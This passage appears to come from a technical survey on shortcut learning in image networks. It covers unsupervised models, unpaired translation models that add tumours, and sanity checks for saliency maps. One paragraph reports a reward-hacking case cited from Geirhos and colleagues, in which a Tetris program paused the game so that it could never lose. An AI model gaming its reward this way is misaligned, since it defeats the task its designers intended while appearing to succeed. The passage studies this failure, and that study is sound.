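Self-supervised networks are a closer comparison for unpaired translation because they also train without correct answers. A typical one turns each image into a list of numbers, and researchers then train small classifiers on those lists.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines shortcut learning in several unsupervised networks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers use the name for correct answers that a network reaches for the wrong reasons.

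Their first case resembles the pneumonia example. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images. The scans without COVID-19 came from two collections, but all the COVID-19 scans came from one of them, a varied set hosted on GitHub. Average accuracy over the two classes was 88.6 per cent. The classifier made no errors on the other collection, but it labelled 40 per cent of the GitHub scans from patients without the disease as COVID-19. That percentage is imprecise, since the test set contained only 25 such scans.

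To find the cause, the researchers traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. In the examples they show, PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 scans because both scans had text printed on them. CLIP, a general network that learns to match pictures with captions, also matched photographs of garbage trucks by a printed logo.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins train a network to produce similar lists of numbers for two altered crops of the same photograph. On pictures of fish, the trained networks responded to the people holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that a person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, so recognising the person is enough to match the crops.

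The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the test images so that the cue no longer helped. The last column gives the new result where they also altered the network to ignore the cue.

| Network and change | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logo added to every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, only fish pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Barlow Twins, only fish pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
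| Network trained with labels, same fish pictures | 86.2% | 84.2% | – |
| D2Neighbors, smoother resizing (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, smoother resizing (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors and PatchCore detect factory defects in MVTec-AD, a dataset also used to study networks that rebuild damage. D2Neighbors scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar normal images. The original resizing method left fine grain that increased every distance. Suppose the grain contributes 6 to the score, other normal variation 2 and a defect 5, and the alarm threshold is 10. A normal product then scores 8 and a defective one 13. Smoother resizing removes the grain, so the scores fall to 2 and 7 and D2Neighbors misses the defect. In the experiment, smoother resizing raised the share of missed defects from 4 to 26 per cent.

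Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these faults come less from the data than from the learning method. The fish results support this, since cropping plausibly explains the focus on people. The comparison between CLIP and the other networks is less clear evidence, because CLIP also learned from different pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues describe their findings as the first of this kind in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the effect in every anomaly detector it studied.

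A flaw in one pretrained recognition network can affect many other networks, because translation researchers use recognition networks to match patches, compute losses and score results. If a recognition network responds to people and ignores fish, a loss built on it may not penalise a translation that distorts the fish.

### How translation differs from classification

Copy-paste in diffusion models closely resembles shortcut learning in classifiers. A reference image cropped from the target predicts the correct output during training, much as a metal token in a chest X-ray predicts pneumonia, but it no longer does so when a user asks for something new. Defect-detection networks that reproduce factory defects instead of removing them also fit this pattern, because their training images have no defects and copying the input is always correct.

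CycleGAN can swap MNIST digits without any misleading cue because its losses allow the swap. A classifier trained with labels would have a high loss if it called every 2 a 6. The pneumonia network and unpaired translation are also hard to test for different reasons. The pneumonia network's test images are too similar to its training images, while unpaired translation often has no correct outputs to compare with.

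The added tumours differ even more from the shortcuts that classifiers learn. If all the labels are correct, the intended rule classifies every training image correctly, so a classifier's shortcut can do equally well in training but no better. When the two image collections contain different shares of tumours, however, a mapping that adds tumours does better in training than the intended one.

Geirhos and colleagues include cases like this in their wider account, under the name "reward hacking". In one, a program that was supposed to learn Tetris paused the game so that it could not lose. The program had maximised its reward, but the reward was badly chosen. The tumour case therefore resembles a badly chosen reward more than a misleading cue in a photograph.

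A translation network's output also reveals much more than a classifier's. A classifier gives the same answer, "pneumonia", whether it used the lungs or the token. In a translated image, anyone can notice a tree in the sky, but an added tumour may look entirely natural, and a hidden copy of an aerial photograph is too faint to see. The output is most useful when the viewer also has the input and knows what should have stayed the same.

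Geirhos and colleagues say a good test needs a well-defined intended answer. Image classification usually has one even for unusual images, since the correct label for a cow on a beach is still "cow". Translation into paintings has no such answer, so researchers have more reason to look inside the network.

### Testing the explanations themselves

Pictures of a network's inner workings can mislead as well. A saliency map marks the input pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for methods that produce such maps:

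- **Random weights.** Replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, and see whether the map changes.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A map that stays the same in these tests cannot explain what the network learned. Maps made from plain derivatives changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives as it works back through the ReLUs, gave almost the same maps even with random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. An edge map looks convincing because people expect a classifier to use the edges of an object.

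Methods that multiply each derivative by the pixel's value can produce similar-looking maps for trained and randomised networks, even when the signed values differ. For example, four pixels of a white digit on a black background might have the values (0, 0, 1, 1). If the derivatives in a trained network are (0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.7), the map is (0, 0, 0.9, 0.7). Random derivatives of (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5, −0.9) give (0, 0, 0.5, −0.9). If the display shows only the size of each value, the digit is visible in both maps, because the black pixels are always zero. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of real networks, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the correlation between the signed values had dropped to zero.

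Later work refined these results without overturning them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two of the affected methods so that much of the bird disappears, as it should. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that every tested method that leaves the derivatives unmodified responds to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

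Passing is only a minimum requirement. Even a meaningless pattern computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would pass, because it would change whenever the weights did.

The linear interpreter should pass the random-weights test, since it multiplies the network's own weights, keeps negative values, and doesn't multiply by the input. The test would still be useful for CycleGAN because an untrained generator's convolutions also have a limited reach. Strong weights near the diagonal of F might therefore appear without any training, whereas window boxes in the columns should appear only with training.

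To adapt the random-labels test to pix2pix, a researcher could pair each building with another building's label map. CycleGAN has no pairs to shuffle, but the researcher could train it on label maps with round windows. If the columns show shapes that the network learned, they should then contain circles.

### Confirming an explanation by changing something

Kauffmann and colleagues produced their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is closely related to multiplying derivatives by pixel values. A logo has sharp edges, so a map might highlight it whether or not the network used it. Their experiments make a convincing case without the maps. Adding logos lowered CLIP's accuracy, and removing the parts of the network that responded most to text restored it. SimCLR's maps had highlighted the truck itself, and adding the logo hardly changed its accuracy (74.8 to 74.5 per cent).

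Editing an image to remove a suspected cue can also introduce artifacts. Shuffling the tiles of a photograph, for example, creates unnatural straight edges where the tiles meet, and a network may fail because of those edges rather than the missing cue. Researchers can check this by making an equally unnatural change that leaves the cue intact.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses explanations to change the training data. The method looks for the regions of a picture whose removal would change the network's answer, for example from "goose" to "coot", a similar bird. It fills those regions with blurred or average colours and trains the network to answer "goose" anyway. With one version of CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.7 per cent on ImageNet and by 18.0 per cent on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. Hiding random parts of training images can also make a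 network more robust, so the gain does not prove that the network relied on the chosen regions. Hiding random regions of the same size would show how much the explanations contributed.

In translation, some of the clearest evidence of shortcut learning has come from changing the training data. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumours in the target scans, and the tumours in CycleGAN's output varied with it. Such experiments take longer than editing an image, and because retraining produces a new network, they can show what causes a shortcut but not whether a particular hospital's network has one. Testing for that requires editing scans and running them through the hospital's own network.
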